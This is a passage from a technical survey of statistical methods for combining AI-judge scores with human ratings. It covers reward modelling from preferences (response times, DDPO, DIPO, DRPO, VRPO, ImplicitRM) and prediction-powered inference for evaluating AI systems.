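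It is less clear how centring achieved this. Tan and colleagues describe their second stage as a ridge regression with a fixed penalty, which is a linear smoother. If it used the same papers for every factor, the shared noise would raise or lower all the estimated rewards equally and would not affect the ranking, even without centring. Some other step must have kept the noise from cancelling, perhaps fitting each factor's regression on a different random subset of papers. The benefit is easier to explain for methods that adapt to their outcomes, such as boosted trees, because an uncentred tree uses its splits to predict $Y^2$.

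On the real papers, centring the context-dependent rule significantly lowered its error in 20 of 36 comparisons and never significantly raised it, but the centred rule was still significantly worse than the fixed list in 16 of 18 comparisons. The simulation was built with large differences between types, whereas peer review, with ten broad aspects and one AI score for each, seems to have small ones.

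### Choosing papers as well as factors

The reward measures average squared error, so a judgement that moves a prediction from 8 to 9 counts as much as one that moves it from 5 to 6, although only the second is likely to change a decision. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) instead proposes that conferences use an AI ranking to send extra reviewers to papers near the acceptance boundary, while people make every decision without seeing the ranking. A conference could use both methods, since the ranking chooses which papers get extra reviewers and the reward is used to choose which questions to ask.

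Fine-tuned allocation is also risky when choosing between items. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared ways of using automatic scores to decide which outputs people should label. Sampling some score ranges more heavily than others gave larger gains in some datasets, but it can increase the error when human verdicts vary on outputs with confident scores. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score ranges. The fixed list of aspects is similarly attractive because it doesn't depend on a noisy estimate of where human judgement will add most.

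### What old reviews cannot show

The reviewers in this experiment had already written complete reviews, and a language model extracted their opinions afterwards, so nobody answered a selected question. A reviewer who has decided to reject a paper may describe its originality and its rigour in the same negative tone, so each extracted judgement also partly reflects the overall verdict. Tan and colleagues therefore expect errors in a real deployment to be higher than theirs.

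One experiment tested part of this problem by using the human judgements from one review to predict the average score given by the paper's *other* reviewers. Two selected aspects still recovered 86% to 94% of the improvement available from all ten, but that improvement was small. Adding one reviewer's ten judgements to the AI signal lowered the error by only 0.016 to 0.043 points, and in five of six configurations the reviewer's judgements alone predicted worse than the AI signal alone. The rule still finds the useful aspects, but one reviewer's judgements of them only weakly predict what other reviewers will think. Asking several reviewers the same two questions might help more than asking one reviewer all ten, but the study did not test this.

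People may also answer differently when an AI system is involved. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found in an online fact-checking experiment that participants put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. Tan and colleagues recommend collecting the human judgement before showing the AI's reasons. They make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer has to read the paper regardless of how many questions they answer afterwards.

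The theory has another gap here, because the convergence theorem assumes that every training paper has human judgements on all the factors. The old reviews left many aspects unmentioned, and the extraction step gave these a neutral score and marked them as unmentioned. This works for predicting from old reviews, but a reviewer who is asked about originality will give an opinion even if they would never have raised the subject. Once a conference collects only three aspects per paper, its new records will also lack the other seven, and the theorem doesn't cover training on such records. The pseudo-outcome for missing factors could cover this case, provided that the conference still collects full reviews for a random sample of papers, selected with known probability.

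### Factors that the rule never selects

Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed ethics and societal impact, and the linear rule never selected that aspect at the budgets Tan and colleagues studied. An example shows why the formula gives this result. Suppose reviewers raise an ethical problem in 2% of papers, and doing so shifts their ethics judgement by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The variance of that judgement is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.25, or about 0.005. A rigour judgement with an unexplained standard deviation of 0.2 has a variance of 0.04, so collecting it is worth about eight times as much if the coefficients are equal. The 2% may include papers that could do serious harm, but average squared error gives that harm no extra weight.

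Reviewers also bias the estimate when they fail to mention problems. If they overlooked ethical problems in the past, the old reviews contain little variation to learn from, and a rule fitted to them will keep directing attention to other issues.

Tan and colleagues propose that the venue name some factors in advance as protected. A person always judges these, and the rule chooses only among the rest. Protecting ethics had about the same effect on error as asking one question fewer under the unprotected rule. The two errors differed by at most 0.0071 points in all 36 configurations. The size of the effect depends on how many questions reviewers answer. For GPT-5-mini with ridge regression, protection raised the error from 0.486 to 0.520 when reviewers answered two questions, but only from 0.474 to 0.475 when they answered four.

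## Learning reward models from preferences

Developers who train language models often show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, because a comparison takes less effort than a rating. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952, connects such choices to a reward function. Let X be a prompt with two responses, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and let Y be 1 if a person prefers $s_1$ and 0 if not. The model is

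$$P(Y=1\mid X) = \sigma\big(r(s_1) - r(s_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

People choose the response with the higher reward 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Developers fit r by logistic regression, then train the language model to write responses with a high estimated reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Errors in the estimated reward function therefore become errors in the model's behaviour.

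This basic version has no nuisance functions. They appear when developers supplement the choices with cheaper signals, or when they want to guard against the Bradley–Terry model being wrong.

### How long people take to choose

When one response is much better, nearly everyone picks it, and further choices reveal little about how much better it is. The time people take is more informative because they tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this through a model from psychology called the EZ diffusion model. In this model, evidence accumulates at an average speed equal to the reward difference, $r(X) = r(s_1) - r(s_2)$, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold at +1 or −1. If Y is now +1 or −1 for the two choices and T is the time to reach the threshold, then

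$$E[Y\mid X] = \tanh r(X), \qquad E[T\mid X] = \frac{\tanh r(X)}{r(X)}.$$

The choice probabilities are those of the Bradley–Terry model with rewards on half the scale. Dividing one expression by the other gives

$$r(X) = \frac{E[Y\mid X]}{E[T\mid X]}.$$

If the reward difference rises from 3 to 4, the share of people choosing the better response rises only from 99.75% to 99.97%, but the average time they take to choose falls by a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25.

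Sawarni and colleagues derive the large-sample variance of the estimated reward for linear reward functions. In the simplest case, where many people compare one pair, their formulas give these variances, to be divided by the number of comparisons:

| Reward difference | Choose the better response | Variance, choices only | Variance, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 101 | 3.0 |
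| 5 | 99.995% | 5,507 | 5.0 |

The variance grows exponentially with the reward difference when the analyst uses only choices, but about linearly when the analyst also uses times.

The obvious way to use the identity is to estimate the expected time $t(X) = E[T\mid X]$ and then choose r to minimise

$$E\big[(Y - r(X)\,\hat t(X))^2\big].$$

This loss is sensitive to relative errors in $\hat t$ because its minimum is at $E[Y\mid X]/\hat t(X)$. For example, if the true reward difference is 2, the expected time is 0.482, and a $\hat t$ that is 10% too high gives an estimated reward difference of 1.82.

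Sawarni and colleagues replace this loss with

$$E\Big[\big(Y - (T - \hat t(X))\,\tilde r(X) - r(X)\,\hat t(X)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\tilde r$ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, for example from a logistic regression on the choices alone. The two nuisance functions are therefore $\hat t$ and $\tilde r$. To check orthogonality, take the conditional mean given X and solve for the best r. Since $E[Y\mid X] = r_0t_0$, where $r_0$ and $t_0$ are the true functions, the minimum is at

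$$r = \frac{r_0t_0 - (t_0-\hat t)\,\tilde r}{\hat t} = r_0 + \frac{(\hat t - t_0)(\tilde r - r_0)}{\hat t}.$$

The error contains only the product of the two first-stage errors, so its derivative at the truth is zero in every direction. In the example, if $\hat t$ is again 10% too high and $\tilde r$ is 1.7 instead of 2, the estimate is 1.97.

For linear reward functions, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the estimate is approximately normal, with the same variance as if the expected times were known. Their proof assumes that the error of $\hat t$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ and that the product of the errors of $\hat t$ and $\tilde r$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. For example, if the error of $\hat t$ shrinks like $n^{-0.4}$, the error of $\tilde r$ only has to shrink slightly faster than $n^{-0.1}$. The separate condition on $\hat t$ seems to come from how the proof bounds its terms,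 since the exact bias contains no squared error in $\hat t$. For more flexible reward functions, they apply Foster and Syrgkanis's first theorem.

The analyst can also skip the regression for response times and set $\hat t = \tanh(\tilde r)/\tilde r$. The loss stays orthogonal, but $\tilde r$ is then the only nuisance function. The product of the two first-stage errors becomes roughly the square of the error in $\tilde r$, so an accurate model of response times can no longer make up for a poor first estimate of the reward.

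People also need time to take in the options before they start weighing them, and the analyst has to subtract this non-decision time from the recorded time. Subtracting the wrong value causes a first-order error under the formula above, although Sawarni and colleagues state that the effect is only second-order. If the analyst subtracts d too much from every time, T and $\hat t$ both fall by d, so their difference still averages zero and doesn't correct the error. The estimate becomes $r_0t_0/(t_0-d)$. In the example, subtracting 0.05 too much gives 2.23 instead of 2. This matters especially for language models, because reading time depends on the length and difficulty of the two responses.

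All the experiments used simulated choices and times. In one set, the true reward functions were random three-layer neural networks, and each method learned from 2,000 comparisons without knowing the threshold. With the threshold at 2.5, the mean squared error was 20.2 for choices alone, 13.2 for the fragile loss and 10.1 for the orthogonal loss. Regret, the reward lost by picking whichever option has the higher estimate, was 0.376, 0.317 and 0.309, in the same order. The orthogonal loss had the lowest squared error at all eleven thresholds, but the fragile loss had slightly lower regret at two of them. Using the times therefore accounted for most of the improvement in decisions, and orthogonality mainly made the size of the estimated rewards more accurate.

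Sawarni and colleagues also used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images that AI models generated from text prompts. They treated the scores from an existing model, PickScore, as the true reward and simulated choices and response times from the diffusion model. The orthogonal loss again gave lower squared error and regret than the other two losses. Because the choices and response times were simulated, the experiment shows that the method can handle realistic prompts and images but doesn't test whether people's response times follow the diffusion model.

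Besides cross-fitting, the analysis covers a single split of the data and data reuse, in which both stages use all the data. The error bound for reuse has to cover every combination of reward and nuisance functions that might be fitted, while the bound for splitting covers only the reward functions, so the guaranteed error shrinks faster with splitting as the sample grows. However, reuse gives each stage twice as much data, so the bounds alone don't determine which method is better for a given sample.

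### Few human labels and many AI labels

An AI judge can compare pairs of responses too, but its choices may differ systematically from people's, for example because it prefers longer answers. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a developer has N comparisons labelled by an AI judge and a smaller number, n, labelled by people. The judge can also label the n comparisons that people labelled. A denotes the judge's choice.

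Their first method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta\log\{\pi(s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\}$ as the reward of a response, where $\pi(s)$ is the probability that the model in training writes s, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the same probability for the starting model, and β controls how far the model may move. If D is the difference between these rewards for $s_1$ and $s_2$, the loss on one comparison is the Bradley–Terry loss,

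$$\ell(\pi;X,Y) = -\log\sigma\big((2Y-1)\,D\big).$$

Debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO) averages this loss over the AI labels and subtracts an estimate of the bias:

$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{AI-labelled}}\ell(\pi;X_i,A_i) \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} w_i\,\big\{\ell(\pi;X_i,A_i)-\ell(\pi;X_i,Y_i)\big\}.$$

This has the same form as the pseudo-outcome for missing ratings, with losses in place of ratings. The weight $w_i$ is a density ratio, the likelihood of the two responses under the source of the AI-labelled data divided by their likelihood under the source of the human-labelled data. It replaces the $1/e$ used for missing ratings, and it equals 1 if both kinds of comparison come from the same source.

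Density ratios are hard to estimate for text because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens (words or pieces of words). If one model gives each token a probability only 2% higher than another model does, the ratio for a 200-token response is $1.02^{200}$, or about 52.

The correction has a simple form. Because $\ell(\pi;X,1)-\ell(\pi;X,0) = -D$, the bracket equals $-(A-Y)D$. If the estimated weights are $\hat w$, the corrected loss is therefore off, on average over the human-labelled comparisons, by

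$$E\big[(\hat w - w)\,(g_A - g)\,D\big],$$

where g is the probability that a person prefers $s_1$ and $g_A$ is the probability that the judge does. The error is a product again, but $g_A - g$ only shrinks if the judge improves. With a fixed judge, errors in the weights have a first-order effect, multiplied by the judge's bias.

The bound that Xia and colleagues prove is less precise because it uses $\nu$, the rate at which individual human and AI labels disagree. The reward that the trained model loses relative to the best possible one is at most of order

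$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac vN} + \sqrt{\frac{v\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\|\hat w - w\|\right),$$

where v measures how complex the class of candidate models is and $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on certain probabilities and ratios. In the second term, 1,000 human labels with a 20% disagreement rate count like 5,000 human labels. However, $\nu$ can be large even for a perfect judge. If people prefer $s_1$ 60% of the time and the judge's choices match that probability exactly, the two labels still disagree 48% of the time.

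The corrected loss may also have no minimum. If the judge preferred $s_1$ and the person preferred $s_2$, that comparison contributes $w_iD/n$, which falls without limit as D becomes more negative. A model flexible enough to memorise individual comparisons can therefore keep lowering the loss without learning anything general. Xia and colleagues exclude this in their theory by limiting the complexity of the models and bounding the probability ratios, and in practice they trained for only two or three epochs (passes through the data).

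Most of the DDPO experiments used AI labels made by flipping 40% of the original labels at random. The correct label was then restored for a random 20% of comparisons. The original labels came from people for summaries and dialogue, and from GPT-4o-mini for film reviews. The table shows how often an automated evaluator preferred the trained model's response to a comparison response. The last row uses a small language model as the AI judge and a larger one in place of people. The two models' labels agreed 62% of the time.

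| Task | DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on reliable labels only | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The correction clearly beats mixing the labels, but it closed less of the gap when the AI's errors came from a real model than when labels were flipped at random. Random flips are an easy kind of error because they pull every preference towards 50:50 and never favour, say, longer answers. The comparisons with flipped labels also all come from one source, so every weight is 1 and those experiments don't test the density ratios.

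It is also unclear how much the AI labels helped, because neither comparison model was trained on the human-labeled 20% alone. In the simplest case, the target is an average preference and people choose each response half the time. A human label then has a variance of 0.25, while the difference between a human label and an AI label that disagrees with it 40% of the time has a variance of 0.4. A full correction is therefore noisier than the plain average of the same human labels. It helps in this case only if the two labels disagree less than 25% of the time, or if the analyst gives the AI labels less weight.

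Debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), their second method, drops the Bradley–Terry model. It maximises the probability that people prefer the trained model's response to one from the starting model, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. To estimate this probability, DIPO takes the win rate according to the AI judge and subtracts a weighted average of the gap between the judge's and people's choices. The nuisance functions are g, estimated by the judge's probabilities, and the policy that generated the human-labelled responses. The bias is of the order of the product of the errors in these two estimates.

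Xia and colleagues prove that this estimate has a smaller mean squared error than one from human labels alone, and that it reaches the lowest possible variance when N is much larger than n. The proof requires both errors to shrink to zero and their product to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. If the judge has a lasting preference for long answers, its error does not shrink to zero. The estimated win rate is still unbiased if the developer knows the policy that generated the responses, but the efficiency result no longer applies. To restore it, the developer could first learn how the judge's choices relate to people's, as Chen and colleagues do for average ratings.

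The reward function disappears from the bound for DIPO, which is on the lost win rate:

$$O\left(\beta + \sqrt{v\Big(\frac1n+\frac1N\Big)} + v\Big(\frac1n+\frac1N\Big) + \text{product of errors}\right).$$

The number of human labels appears in this bound without the factor $\nu$, so a good judge doesn't increase the effective number of human labels, although it does in the bound for DDPO.

All the DIPO experiments used language models in place of people. On film reviews, the win rate was 79.9% with uncorrected mixed labels, 87.4% with DIPO and 96.4% with only reliable labels. But Sampled IPO, an earlier method without the correction, beat DIPO in four of seven comparisons across the three tasks, once by 6.7 points. DIPO+, a variant that adds an estimate from the human labels alone, beat DIPO in all seven. This fits the variance calculation above, since DIPO+ relies less on a noisy judge.

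### When the preference model or the reference policy is wrong

Even with only human labels, the Bradley–Terry model may not describe people's choices, and the developer may be wrong about the reference policy (the model that wrote the responses people compared), for instance if the comparisons come from a public dataset. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), which needs either the preference model or the reference policy to be correct, but not both.

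DRPO has the same target as DIPO, the probability that people prefer the new model's response to one from the reference policy. For each human comparison it computes

$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^2 E_{s\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(s,s_a)\big] + \frac12\left(\frac{\pi(s_1)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_1)} - \frac{\pi(s_2)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_2)}\right)\big(Y-\hat g(s_1,s_2)\big),$$

where $\hat g(s,s')$ is the estimated probability that people prefer s to s'. The first part is a plug-in estimate that compares new responses with the two old ones. The second part corrects it with the gap between the person's choice and the prediction. The minus sign is there because every comparison of $s_1$ with $s_2$ is also a comparison of $s_2$ with $s_1$.

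Suppose the new model is three times as likely as the reference policy to write $s_1$ and half as likely to write $s_2$. The weight is then (3 − 0.5)/2 = 1.25. If the predicted chance that the person would choose $s_1$ was 60%, and the person did choose it, the correction is 1.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

The nuisance functions are $\hat g$ and $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the bias is of the order of the product of their errors. Xu and colleagues extend this result to the trained model. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, their bound on the reward lost by DRPO contains the product of the reward model's error and the reference policy's error. In place of this product, the bound for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for training against a fitted reward model, contains the reward model's error alone, and the bound for DPO contains the reference policy's error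 alone. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that DRPO always does better than PPO or DPO.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the estimated win rate was doubly robust on film reviews, where they knew the true value was 0.681. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with a model that had not learned to write reviews, or both. When both were wrong, the estimate's mean squared error over 500 simulations was much larger than when at least one was right, and it hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons.

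The training results depended on which problem was present. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the assumed reference policy was wrong, a GPT-4o-based evaluator preferred DRPO's summaries to those of each of seven DPO variants between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time. On general instructions, a model trained with DRPO on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dialogues beat the starting model 84.8% of the time. Dr. DPO and rDPO, two DPO variants designed for data with some wrong preference labels, did better, at 90.9% and 85.7%. The dialogue data probably contain such labels, and double robustness doesn't protect against them because its correction relies on the same labels.

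Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, aim mainly at lower variance. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), keeps a simple reward model with parameters θ, which may be wrong, and adds a more flexible auxiliary preference model. Let $\bar\ell(\theta;X)$ be the loss of the simple model averaged over the choices that the auxiliary model predicts for X. The new loss is the average over human comparisons of

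$$\ell(\theta;X,Y) - \bar\ell(\theta;X) + E\big[\bar\ell(\theta;X^*)\big],$$

where $X^*$ is the same prompt with two fresh responses from the reference policy. Since the developer can generate fresh responses at almost no cost, the last term has little noise. If the reference policy is right, the last two terms cancel on average, so a bad auxiliary model can't bias the result. This is the same advantage that a known labelling probability gives for an average rating.

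The cancelled terms help only when the simple reward model is wrong. The model then fits some pairs too high and others too low, so the estimate varies with which pairs are in the human sample. Averaging over fresh pairs removes this variation. If the reward model is right, each pair's expected gradient at the true parameters is zero, so there is no such variation to remove, and Ye and colleagues prove that the large-sample gain is then zero. When the reward model is wrong, VRPO brings the estimate closer to the best version of that model, but it doesn't recover the reward that even the best version would lose.

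In theory, VRPO is also doubly robust, but only if the reward model and the form of the preference model are both correct, and in that case it does not reduce large-sample variance. In a film-review simulation where the reward model was probably wrong, however, having either the auxiliary model or the reference policy right still gave higher rewards than having neither right.

On the dialogue data, a GPT-based evaluator preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on how much randomness the models used. It preferred VRPO's responses to Dr. DPO's 64% of the time with no randomness and 53% with the most. Ye and colleagues built VRPO on DPO-hinge, a version of DPO with a different loss. DPO-hinge alone lost to ordinary DPO, so the change of loss doesn't explain VRPO's gain. On general instructions, VRPO beat the starting model 93.8% of the time, compared with 90.9% for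 Dr. DPO. On the Reddit summaries, VRPO still beat DPO when the reference policy was wrong, but by a smaller margin.

VRPO did better than DRPO on the general instructions (93.8% against 84.8%), although DRPO has the stronger guarantee against wrong models. This is probably because VRPO doesn't use density ratios, which DRPO has to clip to keep training stable. Clipping adds bias in the same way as a floor on the labelling probability.

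### When users choose what to rate

Users give many signals unprompted, such as copying or sharing a response. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to learn a reward model from these signals in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They assume that a user copies a response only if the user likes it (Y = 1) and also has the habit of acting on such responses (L = 1), so the data contain only the product YL. A user who doesn't copy a response may dislike it or may have no use for a copy, as often happens in casual conversation.

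This is harder than ordinary missing data, where the analyst knows which responses have a rating. Here L is hidden whenever the response is not copied. The method, ImplicitRM, fits one model for the probability of liking a response and another for the probability of acting. For each response that nobody copied, it uses the two models to estimate the probabilities that the user liked it without acting, disliked it while ready to act, or neither liked it nor would have acted. It then retrains both models with these probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps.

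Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the estimated chances are exactly right. The loss is linear in these chances, so errors in them generally have a first-order effect. A more basic problem is that the data alone can't separate liking from acting. If users copy 40% of similar responses, they may like 80% and copy half of those, or like 50% and copy 80% of those. The likelihood depends only on the product of the two probabilities, so swapping the two models leaves it unchanged. Something else, such as the shape of the models or their starting values, has to distinguish them.

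To test ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues took three datasets with explicit ratings and simulated which positive ratings would lead to a copy. ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true preferences, more than any of the fifteen other methods. SelectMix, a method for noisy labels, had a smaller average absolute error than ImplicitRM on two of the datasets. The standard doubly robust method explained 10%, 23% and 50%. Treating every uncopied response as disliked did better on the first and third datasets, explaining 12% and 55%. The doubly robust correction requires data on which responses were judged, and this data is wrong when silence is treated as a negative judgement.

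A developer could avoid the problem by having people rate a random sample of responses and using copying only as a feature in the outcome model, just as an AI score might be used. The corrected average rating would then be unbiased regardless of why users copy responses.

### What the methods assume about choices

| Method | Assumption about people's choices | Effect of first-stage errors |
|---|---|---|
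| Response times | Diffusion model, with the same rewards for everyone | Product of the errors in expected time and first reward estimate |
| DDPO | Bradley–Terry | Product of the error in the weights and the judge's bias |
| DIPO | No particular form | Product of the errors in generating policy and preference model |
| DRPO | No particular form | Product of the errors in reference policy and preference model |
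| VRPO | A reward model that may be wrong | No bias from the auxiliary model if the reference policy is right |
| ImplicitRM | Copying requires both liking and acting | First-order |

The response-time loss and DRPO have a full second-order guarantee because the developer can collect more data to reduce both of the errors being multiplied. DDPO and DIPO have the same structure, but their guarantee is second-order only if the judge's bias also shrinks. VRPO's main guarantee is about variance.

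The assumption that everyone has the same rewards is unrealistic, but response times make it less harmful. Suppose three quarters of people prefer $s_1$ by 3 and one quarter prefer $s_2$ by 3. The average reward difference is 1.5. A model fitted only to the choices, about 75% for $s_1$, gives 0.55, because it treats disagreement between people as weak preference. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives exactly 1.5, since everyone decided quickly. In general, this ratio averages individual reward differences weighted by decision time, so undecided people count more.

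Without a reward function, which response is best can depend on the reference policy. Suppose 60% of people prefer response a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 60% prefer c to a. No reward function can reproduce these choices. If the reference policy writes all three equally often, each wins half of its comparisons. But if it writes b 80% of the time and the others 10% each, a wins 57% of its comparisons, b 50% and c 43%. DIPO and DRPO would then train the model to write a, but if the reference policy mostly wrote c, they would train it to write b.

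## Estimating the value of a policy or AI system

The developer with 10,000 responses first wanted the average rating that people would give all of them. Deciding whether to release a system, or which of two versions is better, often requires only such averages. An average is also the easiest quantity for the method to estimate, because when the responses that people rate are chosen at random, a bad AI judge only makes the estimate less precise.

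### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose people have rated $n$ responses and only the judge has scored the other $N$. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced earlier, corrects the judge's average on the unrated responses by its average error on the rated ones:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \bar A_{\text{unrated}} - (\bar A_{\text{rated}} - \bar Y_{\text{rated}}).$$

If the judge averages 7.4 on the unrated responses and 7.2 on the rated ones, and people average 6.5 on the rated ones, the estimate is 7.4 − (7.2 − 6.5) = 6.7. If every judge score were one point higher, the estimate would be the same, because the extra point cancels.

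The tuned version, PPI++, adds a weight $\lambda$ for the judge:

$$\hat\theta(\lambda) = \bar Y_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\,(\bar A_{\text{unrated}} - \bar A_{\text{rated}}).$$

The estimate is the average of the human ratings at $\lambda = 0$ and the PPI estimate at $\lambda = 1$. It is unbiased for any $\lambda$ chosen without looking at the ratings.

Both are special cases of the augmented estimator, the average of the pseudo-outcomes for missing ratings. With random labelling the labelling probability is $n/(n+N)$. If the outcome model is a straight line in the judge's score, $\hat m = c_0 + cA$, the average pseudo-outcome is

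$$\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{\text{all}}\hat m + \frac1n\sum_{\text{rated}}(Y-\hat m) = \bar Y_{\text{rated}} + c\,\frac{N}{n+N}\,(\bar A_{\text{unrated}} - \bar A_{\text{rated}}).$$

This is PPI++ with $\lambda = cN/(n+N)$. The best c is the slope from a regression of human ratings on judge scores, so the best $\lambda$ is that slope times the unrated share. With that choice the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right),$$

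where $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the human ratings and $\rho$ is their correlation with the judge's scores. The table applies this to the developer's 1,000 ratings, assuming that scores and ratings vary equally. It shows how many human ratings a plain average would need for the same precision.

| Correlation of judge and people | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 584 | 1,037 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 1,290 |
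| 0.7 | 1,406 | 1,789 |
| 0.9 | 3,214 | 3,690 |

When the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings is below about 0.56, PPI gives a worse estimate than the human ratings alone. PPI++ avoids this, apart from a small loss of precision from estimating $\lambda$, but the judge's scores must still correlate very strongly with human ratings to replace many of them.

### When a straight line is not enough

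PPI++ multiplies every judge score by the same number, while the efficient estimator uses the curve $E[Y \mid A]$, the average human rating at each judge score. With yes-or-no labels, the judge's score takes only two values, so a straight line fits the curve exactly and the two estimators have the same large-sample variance. With more than two scores, PPI++ has a larger large-sample variance whenever the curve is not a straight line.

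Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The human outcome averages 1 for items the judge scores 1, 2 for items it scores 2, and a value that they raised from 3 to 9 for items it scores 3. All four estimators they compared are centred on the true value, but when the third average is 9 and 200 of 2,000 items are labelled, their settings imply standard errors of 0.26 for the human labels alone, 0.21 for PPI, 0.14 for PPI++ and 0.11 for the efficient estimator.

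They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which. For three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, they kept a random tenth of the votes and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge every comparison. Over 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals based on the judge alone almost always contained the true win rate in some cases and never did in others, depending on whether the judge's errors canceled out. Intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator contained it close to 90% of the time. They were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI.

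Those intervals are no narrower than the human votes alone would give. The usual formula gives a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide for 41 to 49 votes. The judges were weak predictors of human votes. In comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.2 chose Claude in 64% of the cases where people preferred Claude and 50% of those where people preferred Qwen. The correction protected the estimate from the judge's errors, but the judge's verdicts contained too little information to make the estimate more precise.

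### Learning the curve from the same ratings

An analyst who fits the curve to the human ratings needs cross-fitting. Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès call this version of PPI "cross-prediction". Its formula, given earlier, averages the predictions of all the folds' models over the unrated responses.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a close variant. They compute the average prediction from one curve fitted to all the labels and use held-out curves only for the residuals. The curve is a non-decreasing step function of the judge's score, or of an index that combines the score with the response's length. Their test used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems: a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same model run again, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a version told to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge,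 and GPT-5 supplied the labels that stood in for human ratings. The experiment therefore tests the statistical method but provides little evidence about how well a cheap model predicts human ratings, since two models from the same company may well agree more than a model and a person would.

Without calibration, the typical error in a system's average quality was 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value. Calibration reduced the error to 0.023. Intervals that treated the fitted curve as known contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time, because they left out how much the curve would change with a different sample of labels. With 50 labels among 1,000 prompts, that variation accounted for about 90% of the estimate's variance. Refitting the curve in every bootstrap sample and adding the residual correction raised coverage to between 93% and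 99%.

Calibration improved rankings much less. The raw judge put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the right order, and calibrating its score raised this only to 91.8%, because applying the same increasing curve to every system tends to preserve their order. Adding response length to the calibration raised the figure to 94.4%, presumably because the judge's scores were too high for some wordy systems. In the most favourable setting, with all the prompts and 5% of them labelled, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly for about $4, compared with $55 for labelling everything.

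### Ratings from one system, estimates for another

Part of that saving came from collecting labels only for the first Llama model and reusing its curve for the other four systems. Responses from those four had no chance of being labelled, so the condition $e(X) > 0$ fails if $X$ includes the system that produced the response. The estimate for each of the four is then right only if the residuals $Y - \hat m$ also average zero for that system.

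Landesberg and Narayan check this by averaging the residuals over labelled responses from each new system. With a quarter of the responses labelled, the curve passed this check for three of the systems but overrated the unhelpful one by 0.31. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 0.065. They recommend labelling about 50 to 200 responses per system, but an audit of that size can miss small biases. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit of 100 responses has a standard error of 0.02 and will reliably detect only biases above about 0.06, while the differences between good systems may be smaller than that. A developer could also use the audit labels to correct the average, which restores the ordinary estimator for that system.

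Reweighting logged responses, using the probability that each system would have written them, was a poor substitute for generating new ones. Standard reweighting ordered 38% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance, and stabilising the weights raised this only to 47%. The stabilised weights passed the usual diagnostic, which checks whether a few responses dominate the average. But for the systems other than the rerun, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses resembled what the new system typically writes, and reweighting cannot make up for missing responses. The recorded text probabilities were also unreliable, since even the rerun of the same model got very uneven weights. A doubly robust combination of the reweighted logs and fresh responses did no better than fresh responses alone (94.1% against 94.4%).

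The labelled sample can also differ from the rest in how much people liked the responses. For yes-or-no ratings, an older method called the Rogan–Gladen estimator can handle this. It estimates how often the judge approves of responses that people accept and of responses that they reject, then solves for the acceptance rate.

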